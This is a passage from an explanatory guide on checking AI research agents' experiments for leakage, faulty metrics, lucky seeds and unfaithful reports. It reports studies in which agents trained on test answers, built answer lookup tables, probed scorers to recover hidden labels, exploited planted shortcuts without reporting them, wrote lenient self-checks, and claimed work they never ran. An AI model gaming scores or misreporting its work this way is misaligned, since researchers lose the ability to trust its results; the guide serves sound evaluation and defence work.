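A team can get better evidence about its own agent by planting faults in small runs, such as shifting the training labels by one token, setting the rewards to zero, corrupting one device's output or raising the learning rate. The agent should state a cause before it tries any fix, and the team should score the cause and the fix separately. Giving the agent the full log for some runs and only the final loss for others would show how much it depends on clues in the log.

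Some of the test runs should have no fault, because when bugs are rare, most alarms can be false. If 5% of real runs contain a silent bug, and an agent catches 80% of the bugs but also raises an alarm on 10% of healthy runs, only about 30% of its alarms will be real. A team that planted a fault in every test run could measure the 80% detection rate but not the false alarm rate.

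## Checking results that look too good to be true

Unlike a loss spike, a fault that raises the score often doesn't prompt anyone to look for a cause, because it looks like the improvement the researcher was hoping for. The fault is either leakage, which lets the model learn from the test data, or an error in the code that computes the score. Rerunning with new seeds rarely exposes either one.

### How leaks raise a score

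The most direct leak is training on the test questions. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which Claude directed the training of small language models for a programming test. Under rules that forbade training on the test, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 5.5% after two hours of work and 53.0% after ten. When the researchers removed those rules, one two-hour run scored 4.3%, while Claude cheated in two others, which scored 86.0% and 99.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but 99.4% after two hours is suspicious even without a statistical test, because training within the rules produced only 53.0% after ten.

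Most leaks are less obvious. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured five of them by training pairs of models on the same split of the same data, one with the leak and one without. The measure was AUC, a model's chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one. The averages cover eight small datasets and three simple kinds of model:

| Leak | Average change in AUC (points) |
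|---|---|
| Replacing categories with average outcomes that include the test rows | +2.42 |
| Choosing the most predictive columns using all the labels | +1.93 |
| Copying 20% of the test rows into the training set | +1.52 |
| Scaling the columns using all the rows | −0.01 |
| Filling gaps with medians of all the rows | −0.11 |

The leak in the first row comes from target encoding, which replaces a category such as a postcode with the average outcome in that category. If the average includes the test rows, each row's own answer becomes part of its input, with a weight of roughly one over the number of rows in the category. In logistic regression, the leak added 5.87 points with about two rows per category and 0.61 points with fifty. Column selection leaks when it uses all the labels, including the test labels, because it keeps columns that match the test answers by chance. Sharma added at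 least 150 columns of pure noise to each dataset, and some of them matched in this way.

All of these averages would look plausible, so a believable score is no evidence that the test data stayed separate. The effect also varies widely by dataset. Target encoding added 9.8 points on one and nothing on another, where the AUC without the leak was already close to 1. The models were simple and Sharma deliberately added the useless columns, so the figures can't be used to predict how much a leak would add to a language model's benchmark score. They do suggest which leaks to check first. Scaling with all the rows is a mistake, but in these tests it would not have explained a surprising gain.

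Other preprocessing can do more damage. Researchers sometimes balance a dataset by creating extra examples of a rare class by blending neighbouring real ones. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) warns that doing this before splitting off the test set puts blends of test rows into the training set. It also cites a survey in which Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found documented leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields, so human researchers make these mistakes too.

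A random train-test split can leak information even when no row appears twice. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests methods for detecting false answers from language models, using a dataset with several questions about each person. One detector had an AUC of 0.765 when all the questions about a person stayed on one side of the split, and 0.904 when the questions were split at random. Another detector's AUC rose only from 0.908 to 0.917. The paper notes that the two procedures also formed the test set differently, so having the same people on both sides may not explain the first detector's whole 0.14 rise.

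An agent can also leak test data without seeing the labels, by using the test score to choose its settings. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so no model's true accuracy can exceed 50%, and the agent scores 100 independent sets of predictions on 20 test rows. The best set will get about 77% right on average. With 2,000 test rows, the best would get about 52.8%. An agent that repeatedly calls the grader to choose a classification threshold is also selecting on the test score, though this inflates the score less because its attempts are similar to one another. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) calls this test-set erosion. Its symptom is a test score that rises from one version of the analysis to the next without a matching gain on independent data.

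### A log-loss of exactly zero

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, document an evaluation bug that produced a perfect score. An agent was working on a competition to predict people's preferences between two chatbots. For each pair of answers, its model gave probabilities that the person preferred A, preferred B or called a tie. The competition scored these by log-loss:

L = −(1/N) · Σᵢ Σₖ yᵢₖ · log pᵢₖ

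Here N is the number of comparisons, pᵢₖ is the probability the model gave to outcome k in comparison i, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the other two. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives each outcome a probability of one third scores log 3, or 1.10.

The data had one column per outcome, with a 1 in the column of the winner. To turn these columns into a single label, the agent used a function that returns the name of the winning column, such as "winner_model_b". Its comment in the code described the labels as 0, 1 and 2. It then told the scoring function to expect those numbers. In simplified form:

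```
y = df[columns].idxmax(axis=1)              # text labels, not numbers
log_loss(y, predictions, labels=[0, 1, 2])  # 0.0 for any predictions
```

The scoring function sets y to 1 where a label matches an entry in the list. The labels are text and the entries are 0, 1 and 2, so nothing matches and every y stays at 0, which makes the sum 0 too. Hambardzumyan and colleagues show this with three comparisons, won by B, A and B. They use the same arbitrary prediction for each, with 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for a tie. The correct loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20, but the function returns 0.0 without an error message.

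The search ranked this solution first, although the model behind it was unremarkable. No later solution could have beaten its score, because log-loss can't go below zero. A search that relied on the agent's own scores would have kept the solution indefinitely and based further attempts on it, even though its score was meaningless. AIRA2 avoids this by scoring solutions outside the agent's control.

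The score should have stopped the search because it was impossible. A loss of zero requires the model to give a probability of 1 to every person's choice, but people disagree about which chatbot answer is better. If 60% of people prefer answer A in a pair, 25% prefer answer B and 15% call a tie, a forecaster who knows those percentages exactly will still average a loss of 0.94 on that pair. A search program could halt automatically whenever a score reaches the limit of its metric, and resume only after somebody has explained the score.

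A perfect score can be invalid even when the metric code works. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, an agent in the same project downloaded the public dataset, extracted the test answers and built a table to look them up. It scored 1.0, compared with a best published result of 0.78. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' system beat the published record on 11 of 20 tasks, and they audited all 11. They had concerns about five, ranging from this lookup table to pretrained models that had an unfair advantage. They found no problems with the other six, so a record score is a good reason to audit a result but weak evidence that it is wrong.

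### Causing a fault, noticing it and reporting it

An agent can cause a data leak without noticing it, or notice a leak and fail to report it. These failures should be tested separately because they need different fixes.

In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents build models that predict at admission whether a patient will die in hospital. The data included columns with information that nobody has at admission, such as the length of the stay. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash each used such a column in all ten runs when the request mentioned only the score, but in none of ten when it stated that the prediction happens at admission. A Claude Fable 5.1 chat session used no such column in either condition.

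A simple program that kept adding whichever column raised the score most chose the same kind of column, so the leak doesn't require a language model. Adding a one-sentence instruction about the time of prediction takes little effort and appears to prevent the leak with current models, although zero leaks in ten runs is still compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. The instruction worked less well on models that Bao and colleagues had tested a month earlier. DeepSeek-chat still leaked in nine of ten runs, and GPT-4o in four.

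Agents also do this outside medicine. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that two open-source research systems, both now old, used test data during training.

Prasad and colleagues tested all three abilities by planting shortcuts in three artificial datasets. In one, several rows came from the same source, such as a user or device, so an agent could look up the source's earlier values instead of predicting. In another, the training set contained near-copies of the test rows. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so the honest conclusion was that there was nothing to learn. A hidden test set without the shortcuts showed which gains were real. Two language models reviewed 1,258 runs by seven agents and judged that the agent had exploited a shortcut in 57.1% of them. The rate was 82.5% for shared sources, 72.5% for near-copies and 16.3% for coin flips.

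Prasad and colleagues call this cheating, which is harsh for the half of the runs that used the basic instructions. Agents in those runs were told to get the lowest error on the visible test, and using a customer's past average is sensible if the same customers will return. In the other half, agents were told not to keep gains that depended on duplication or shared sources, and to report any they suspected, so this defense doesn't apply. With this added rule, the share of runs exploiting a shortcut fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, where the share fell from 62.2% to 37.8%.

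A third model then classified what the agents had written in the 681 runs that both judges had marked as exploiting a shortcut:

| What the agent wrote | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Named the shortcut and presented it as a successful method | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 16.6% |
| Mentioned only a general risk of overfitting | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness | 6.8% |
| Left no usable text | 0.9% |

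In most of these runs, the agent had seen the shortcut it was exploiting but usually misjudged it or failed to report it. The rule helped somewhat with reporting. Among runs that exploited the shortcut both with and without the rule, the share that questioned the method rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. Nearly three-quarters still did not call the method invalid, even though the rule explicitly asked agents to report such problems. Asking agents to label each experiment as valid, invalid or unsure made no difference to how often they used the shortcuts.

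The classification covered only runs that used a shortcut, so we can learn little from these figures about agents that noticed one and left it alone. All seven models also have successors, and neither test planted a bug in the metric code, so we still don't know how often a current agent would question a log-loss of 0.0.

Agents report some faults in data without being asked. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex write programs that identify Quran verses in speech transcripts. Both agents independently flagged the same answer in the dataset as probably wrong, and the researchers corrected it. Reporting that error could only help the agents' scores, whereas reporting a leak means giving up the higher score it produced.

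A final self-review is not enough to catch such problems. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 research attempts by eight combinations of model and agent software. Every attempt ended with the agent reviewing its own report, yet the same kinds of failure recurred in all eight combinations. The paper sorted these failures into 45 patterns and concluded that agents do not habitually check what they produced against what they found.

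A separate reviewer finds more failures when it has access to the files. On 50 attempts that experts had labelled, a language model that read only the transcript found 63.5% of the failures, while an agent that could also open the code, logs and data found 80.7%. The agent also had a detailed checklist, so the files may not explain the whole difference.

### Knowing what score to expect

Recognising an implausibly high score requires some expectation of what the score should be. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a new benchmark whose specification predicted that simple baselines would score below 0.6, but they reached the ceiling. A review pointed out the contradiction and traced it to evidence files that revealed the answers. Without the written prediction, the high scores could have looked like evidence of strong models. On another benchmark, scores were near-perfect because two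 of the tasks were textbook bugs that the models had probably memorised.

A language model can estimate in advance how likely a good result is, with moderate accuracy. In his study of 415 proposed experiments, Kanke had each agent state the probability that its experiment would pass a threshold set in advance. He graded the forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The agents scored 0.192 overall, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often other experiments had passed. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.251 on its own experiments, no better than always answering 50%.

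A fresh session of the same model, given only the starting paper and the plans, forecast about as well as the agent that had designed the experiments, so a researcher can get a forecast from a session that isn't involved in the project. Averaging the forecasts of six models gave 0.179.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked language models to predict the size of a gain, which is more useful for spotting implausible results. They used 2,653 real experiments in pretraining, later training and inference. When Claude Opus 5 had only a description to go on, its rankings of untried changes had an average correlation of 0.51 with the measured gains, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The correlation was 0.77 after the model had read the records of earlier experiments in the same setting. Records from other projects also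 raised the correlation, from 0.63 to 0.73 across five pretraining settings.

Records mattered more than the choice of model or the amount of reasoning. In one pretraining setting, the correlations of 13 models ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them. Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort raised it to 0.89. Giving an agent the project's past results can therefore help it recognise a strange result.

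Even with records, the forecasts can reveal only large anomalies. For reinforcement learning on programming tasks, Claude Opus 5's forecasts of the gain were off by an average of 4.2 points. If its errors follow a bell curve, a result three standard deviations above the forecast would beat it by about 16 points. For training a small model on mathematics, the average error was 0.9 points, which lowers that threshold to 3.4 points. A leak that raised the score by two points would go unnoticed in both cases.

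### Four checks, in order

The checks start with one that takes seconds. If retraining is expensive, the fourth should come before the full version of the second.

1. **Compare the score with known ceilings.** The ceiling may be the limit of the metric, the best published result, the rate at which people agree on the answers, or the score that the official answers themselves receive. In the Quran project, where lower is better, the official answers scored 0.008 because two rows had inconsistent labels. Two Codex runs scored 0.006 and 0.005. Beating the official answers was technically possible, since a program could resolve those two rows differently, but it was a good reason to open the code. All three Codex programs contained between 19 and 41 memorised verse numbers. An inflated score doesn't prove that the method is worthless, however. After Askarbekuly and colleagues added a hidden test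 set and made three other changes, the memorising stopped, and Codex's programs identified and split verses in unseen recordings more accurately than Claude Code's.

2. **Shuffle the labels.** Start by shuffling the test labels and rescoring the saved predictions, which needs no training. In the chatbot competition, the loss should have risen to about 1.1 or more. The faulty code would have returned 0.0 again. Then shuffle all the labels in the original data and rerun everything, including the choice of columns and settings. With 1,000 test rows and two equally common classes, accuracy should land between about 47% and 53% in 95% of such reruns. A higher score suggests that the procedure is learning from the test labels. Shuffling after the columns have been chosen would miss that leak.

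3. **Search for duplicates.** Exact copies are easy to find, but a search for them would have found nothing in the near-copy dataset built by Prasad and colleagues. Each row there had 50 columns, and copies differed by a little noise. Two copies were typically 0.15 apart, compared with about 10 for unrelated rows, so measuring the distance from each test row to its nearest training row would have exposed them at once. For text, rewording a question defeats a search for matching strings. Look for shared people, devices or documents as well, then split the data again with each one entirely on one side and see how far the score falls.

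4. **Recompute the metric independently.** Take the saved predictions and the labels from the original source, and calculate the score from its formula without using the agent's code. Test both versions on inputs with known answers, such as equal probabilities for three outcomes, which should give 1.10. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) builds this comparison into a benchmark by recomputing each agent's score with a clean copy of the metric code that the agent can't edit. If the two scores agree, the metric is probably sound, but the predictions may still come from a model that has seen the test.

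No single check covers every fault:

| Fault | Known ceiling | Shuffled labels | Duplicate search | Independent metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items in the training data | Only if extreme | Sometimes | Yes, unless reworded | No |
| Same person on both sides of the split | Rarely | No | Yes, by identifier | No |
| Preprocessing that uses test labels | Rarely | Yes, in a full rerun | No | No |
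| Settings tuned on a small test set | Rarely | Yes, if the tuning is repeated | No | No |
| Faulty metric code | Only if extreme | Often | No | Yes |
| A column recorded too late | Only if extreme | No | No | No |

The last row describes the hospital leak. Shuffling the outcomes also breaks their link with the length of the stay, so a model with the leak falls to chance, as a model without the leak would. To find the leak, researchers need to trace every derived column back to its source and list when each value becomes known. In LeakBench, a filter that looked for suspicious column names failed after the researchers renamed the columns, but a check based on the columns' sources still identified them.

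## Confirming a finding before building on it

A result that passes those four checks may still come from a lucky seed, or hold only for one model and one dataset. A confirmation run repeats a promising configuration to check whether its advantage is real. These runs use compute that could have gone to new ideas, so the researcher has to decide how many are worth doing for each result.

The answer depends on how much work will rest on the result. Suppose an agent plans k follow-up runs, a share q of its claimed improvements are false, and a check that costs r runs catches a share c of the false ones. The check saves compute on average when

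q · c · k > r

The illustrative agent's claims were true only 16% of the time, so q is 0.84. Rerunning both the variant and the baseline takes two runs and catches 75% of its false claims. The check is therefore worthwhile if the agent plans more than 2/(0.84 × 0.75) = 3.2 follow-up runs. If only one claim in ten were false, the threshold would be 27 runs. The formula leaves out the real improvements that the check wrongly rejects, which was 10% of real improvements in that example.

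### Splitting a budget between new candidates and repeats

In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) built Wellocate to measure how well language models make this trade-off. Wellocate is a simulated laboratory campaign in which every candidate has a known true value. Each of the 160,000 candidates is a four-letter string that stands for a protein variant. The agent has 15 rounds of four measurements. Each successful measurement returns the true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 7.3% of that value, and about 15% of measurements fail. Only 7% of candidates work. The simulator rejects orders for the others, and the agent loses the measurement if three replacements in a row are also unusable. At the end, the agent names one candidate, and its score is that candidate's true value.

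Five models saw the full history before each round but had no tools. In the main test, which used artificially generated values, the starting candidate had a value of 6.87 and the best possible one 8.76. The researchers compared the models with a basic script. In each round, the script measured its current best candidate again and used the other three measurements on untried candidates that differed from it by one letter. Neither the script nor the models could tell in advance which untried candidates would work.

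| | Measurements spent on repeats | Lost by never measuring a better candidate | Lost by picking the wrong one | Final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 |
| Basic script | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 |

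The first three models chose well among the candidates they had measured but had measured too few. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched about as widely as the script, but in 78% of campaigns its final pick was a candidate it had measured only once.

The researchers set the script's number of repeats after seeing which number worked best, which gave it an advantage. With no repeats, it scores 7.71, about the same as the models. The comparison therefore shows that a better split of the same budget was possible, but not that any simple script would beat these models.

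Karim and Keon tested three explanations for the excessive repeats. Giving the models a running summary of their readings, or a description of how the values were built, changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. Giving them a menu of ten untried candidates cut that share by 18 to 31 points. The researchers conclude that the models repeat measurements because they run short of new candidates worth trying. On data from a real protein, the menu raised the values of the final picks by more than three units for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek. On the generated values, the menu helped Gemini 2.5 Flash find candidates that were 0.17 better, but the model lost another 0.13 by choosing worse among them.

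A shortage of candidates probably doesn't fully explain the repeated measurements. In a separate one-round test, every candidate was usable and the prompt said that readings were exact, so repeating a measurement could not add information. The three models still used between 24% and 56% of their measurements for repeats.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem, and a final round of checks did not solve it. When the researchers replayed its campaigns and used the last round to recheck its three leading candidates, they recovered only about 23% of what the model had lost by picking the wrong candidate. Using the last two rounds recovered 27%. By then the model had dozens of candidates with a single reading each, too many to check. The researchers suggest confirming leading candidates throughout the campaign.

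One of the study's own findings also needed confirming. Of six planned comparisons between prompts, only one was significant after correction. In that comparison, telling DeepSeek how to choose its final candidate improved its picks by 0.070. On 120 new seeds, the gain was 0.008, with a 95% interval from −0.036 to 0.052. Picks with the extra instruction averaged 7.736 both times, while picks without it rose from 7.664 to 7.728, so the original baseline was apparently low by chance. If Karim and Keon had rerun only the prompt with the extra instruction and reused the old baseline, they would have seen about the same gain as before.

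### From assays to training runs

The right share of repeats depends on how far apart the leading candidates are relative to the noise. On the two real proteins in the study, the best scripts made almost no repeats at the original assay's noise level, because one reading is usually enough to rank candidates that are far apart. The ten best candidates spanned 2.95 and 6.80 noise standard deviations for the two proteins, compared with 0.32 for the generated candidates.

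The same reasoning applies to training runs. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true differences between configurations, and σ the noise floor. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a configuration's real lead over the average configuration after n runs is

expected lead = measured lead × τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

With σ at 0.004 and τ at 0.002, a single run has a multiplier of 0.2 and four runs have a multiplier of 0.5. A configuration that leads by 0.010 after one run therefore has an expected lead of 0.002, which is less than the 0.0025 expected from one that leads by an average of 0.005 over four runs. Early in a project, when changes might differ by 0.02, the multiplier for a single run is 0.96 and a second run adds little. An agent should repeat more runs as the project matures and the remaining differences shrink.

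Wellocate charges the same for measuring a new protein variant as for measuring an old one again. This is closer to machine learning, where a new training configuration and a repeat take about the same compute, than to a laboratory, where making a new variant usually costs more than repeating a measurement. Wellocate differs from machine learning in that its readings contain no bugs and its agents don't need to measure a baseline. Part of the benefit of repeats also came from avoiding rejected orders, although repeats still helped when rejections were free.

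The percentages in the table are therefore poor targets for training agents, especially agents with tools and memory. The two kinds of loss are still useful for reviewing an execution record, because a reviewer can count how many runs repeated an earlier configuration and how many support the one the agent finally kept.

### Scoring outside the agent's control

Repeats are of little use if the agent miscalculates the score or tests each candidate on different data. AIRA2, the system that Hambardzumyan and colleagues built to guard against faults such as the log-loss of zero, uses what they call Hidden Consistent Evaluation. Before the search starts, a program divides the labelled data once and keeps that division for every candidate:

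- The agent trains its models on 80% of the data and can see the labels.
- Another 10% supplies the score that guides the search. A separate container computes that score, and the agent sees the result but not the labels.
- The last 10% is for choosing the final solution once the search has ended. Neither the agent nor the search uses it before then.

A separate test set measures the final solution. The researchers compared this arrangement with one in which agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. They used 30 machine learning competitions with three seeds each, and measured where each solution would have placed among the human entrants, with 100 as the top:

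| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden and consistent | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Reported by the agent | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The gains are 15.0 and 19.7 points, though the paper's text lists them as 13.0 and 18.4. Either pair is large compared with the standard errors of about four points on each score. When agents reported their own scores, another 48 hours of search brought no improvement.

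The comparison changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Using separate data for the final choice seems to have mattered little, because choosing by the search score gave nearly the same result. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that earlier systems were hurt more by noisy evaluation, such as lucky data splits, than by memorising the validation data. That leaves the fixed split and the external scoring as the likely sources of the gain, and both are easy enough to adopt together.

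### A large gain that did not carry over

Hidden labels and external scoring did not prevent overfitting in a longer search at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

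Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 after five more days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. These scores are not a fair comparison of skill, because the agents could invent new methods and check their score on the test data as often as they liked.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an agent that trained with many seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected such tricks.

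The team then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it in the technical report as one with a PGR of 0.78. Their account is more specific and probably right, in which case the team did not test the 0.97 method on the production system.

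Selection on one benchmark may be one reason for the disappointing result, since unlimited scoring made inflated results possible. But the 0.97 method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, two datasets that were not used to discover it. The code score was still about twice the human baseline, so selection cannot explain all of that method's success. These tests provide little evidence about whether selection inflated the 0.78 result.

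Noise explains why the production trial was inconclusive. The 0.5-point gain was within the noise floor, so the method could have had no benefit or a small real one. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the contrast with the earlier success, though the two figures are hard to compare because 0.78 is a share of a gap and 0.5 is a number of points.

The evidence best supports a real but narrow effect. The method corrects the weak model's labels using the strong model's own preferences between two answers. Wen and colleagues found those preferences too weak to correct the labels effectively on the production data. They saw a similar pattern on other datasets with a second method, which relied on the predictions the strong model made before training. That method worked on mathematics but made results worse on code, where those predictions were much poorer.

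The researchers suspect they obtained the preferences badly, because they asked the model only for a one-token choice between A and B. They did not test whether letting it reason first would restore the gain. The trial also changed the model, the data and the training system at the same time, which makes the failure harder to trace.

Anthropic recommends letting agents test their ideas on several datasets during the search. In a later project, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once and reported that the strongest methods generalised. This fits the recommendation but doesn't test it directly, because the task was different. Anthropic left trials on production-grade models for future work.

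### Agents that stop too early

Someone also has to decide when a question is settled, and agents have done this badly on open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days for each. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is facing data unlike its training data. Original authors of the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

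Both agents settled on an answer too soon, one after positive results and the other after negative results, which also need confirmation. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, because the first of its three methods gave some positive results. The tabular agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the kind could exist, although it had 110 hours left. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this argument "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

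The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but they responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of trying a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. The tool's verdicts, mostly "weak reject", were milder than the experts'. Because both papers were poor, a tool that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

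When the researchers repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent made the opposite budgeting error. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money to try out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one at a larger scale.

The personas agent also did its checks in an unhelpful order. It repeated a negative finding on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on a second model family before comparing its method with a rival that had the same training budget. That comparison overturned the paper's main claim, so running it first would have made the larger experiments unnecessary.

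These failures come from very few projects, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result instead of admitting that they had no answer. Even so, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gives good reason not to let an agent decide alone that a finding needs no more work.

### A rule for spending on confirmation

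The amount of checking should grow with what the researcher plans to build on the result:

| Planned use | What to rerun | Data | Scale | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two quick follow-ups | Nothing yet; mark the result "unconfirmed" | None | None | Before planning a third follow-up |
| New baseline for the search | The variant, the old baseline and any close rivals, on fresh seeds | The hidden validation data | Same model size | One leads clearly, or the gap is too small to matter |
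| Published claim | The variant, the baseline and the strongest rival explanation | Data that played no part in the search | Same model size | The planned runs are complete |
| Expensive training run | The variant and the baseline | A second dataset, then the production data | An intermediate size, then the full size | The gain disappears, or survives each step |

Nobody has tested this rule as a whole, and the limit of two follow-ups assumes that most of the agent's claims are false. In the weight-decay example, the agent could try one or two related settings before confirming the 0.004 gap. Before adopting 0.05 as the new baseline, it should rerun both values on fresh seeds, along with any other value that scored nearly as well. Spreading the repeats over several close candidates makes sense because the best value may have scored slightly below another by chance.

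If the advantage survives, the next tests should change one thing at a time. The researcher can first try a second dataset with the same small model, then a larger model with the original dataset. Before starting the full-size run, the researcher should also check that the full-size setup has whatever the method relies on. Anthropic could have first measured the strength of the model's preferences on a sample of production data, which would have taken little compute.

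The researcher should set aside compute for confirmation before the search begins, so that the agent can't use it all on new ideas. A quarter of the total compute, roughly the share Wellocate's script used, is a reasonable first guess when configurations are nearly tied. A person or a fixed rule should determine when to release the reserved compute and when to stop. If it runs out before the finding is settled, the result remains "unresolved" and the old baseline stays. If some is left over, the agent can use it to retest promising ideas that it dropped after a single small experiment.

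## Checking the written report against what was run

A report can mislead the researcher even when confirmation runs support the finding. Suppose an agent trains a model with a weight decay of 0.05 on seven new seeds. Six runs finish, with validation losses of 3.271, 3.274, 3.275, 3.276, 3.279 and 3.284, and the seventh diverges. The baseline averages 3.280. The agent writes: "Over five seeds, lower weight decay reduced the average loss from 3.280 to 3.275. The gain comes from better prediction of rare words, and it also holds on a second dataset."

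The arithmetic is correct, but the agent presented five seeds as the whole experiment. It left out the worst finished run, and including it would have reduced the improvement to 0.0035. It also left out the failed run, although a setting that makes one run in seven diverge may not be worth using. No run measured the loss on rare words, so the stated cause is a guess. The agent planned to train on the second dataset but never did. A reader who has only the report can't detect these problems.

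### 135 papers on open questions

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such defects occur. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15, with no time limit. They received the original paper, its code and data, and written rules of conduct, including one that every reported number must trace to a log.

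GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine models under test, graded every submission four times with access to the files. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed at least one integrity criterion. Many had several defects:

| Defect | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't do | 68 |
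| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| A comparison or conclusion is misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports baseline results | 15 |
| The agent typed results into the code and presented them as computed | 2 |

Every paper from six of the agents failed, including those from Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 and GPT-6 Astra on 4.

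The pass mark was strict because a paper had to meet all of its integrity criteria, about 18 on average. But when Lee and colleagues lowered it to 90% of the criteria, which allows about one failure, 104 papers still failed.

The choice of grader matters more. In *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the papers and passed 12 on integrity, while the original grader had passed 6. Both graders found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the exact count of 114.

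Only three of the 15 problems, accounting for 27 of the papers, are labeled "scientific machine learning". At least three more involve training models that predict the energies of molecules or materials. The rest come from fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Any computational project can have these defects, but they may be more or less common in ordinary machine learning experiments.

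### Wrong labels and missing work

To see whether agents make numbers up, Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 211 reported results from these papers by hand and found 53 without proper support. Of those, 47 appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different run, metric or model, and only six did not appear at all. Some papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, a baseline's score as the new method's, or one seed's result as the average of three.

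Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that most unsupported numbers are real results with the wrong label. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appear somewhere in the files, but that alone is weak evidence, because the files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something. When the researchers altered reported values, 88% of the altered values also appeared in the files, almost the same share. In one case, the only match for a reported overhead factor of 1.57 was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The recurring mix-ups between related quantities are better evidence of mislabelling.

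Mislabelling also does not explain the 68 papers that claimed work the agent had not done. Some of these claims were close to the truth. One agent reported ten seeds after running nine, and another reported 400 passes through the training data when its logs showed 320.

Agents may make such claims because they write the report from the plan. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, actions and final reports in thousands of real coding sessions. The reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, which is acceptable in a summary. But the further the work departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead of the work. These were mostly software tasks, so the pattern may be weaker or stronger in experiments.

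An agent's own checks can hide gaps between what it reports and what it ran. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of models at two settings, but its launch script covered only one setting. The model then built a completion check from the script's list, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues found overly lenient self-checks in 58 of the 64 execution records they inspected.

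### Which experiments reach the paper

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports earlier controlled tests of two open-source systems that write whole papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, a task invented so that neither could have seen it in training. The researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a model that knew the rule perfectly should have scored only about 80% or 70%.

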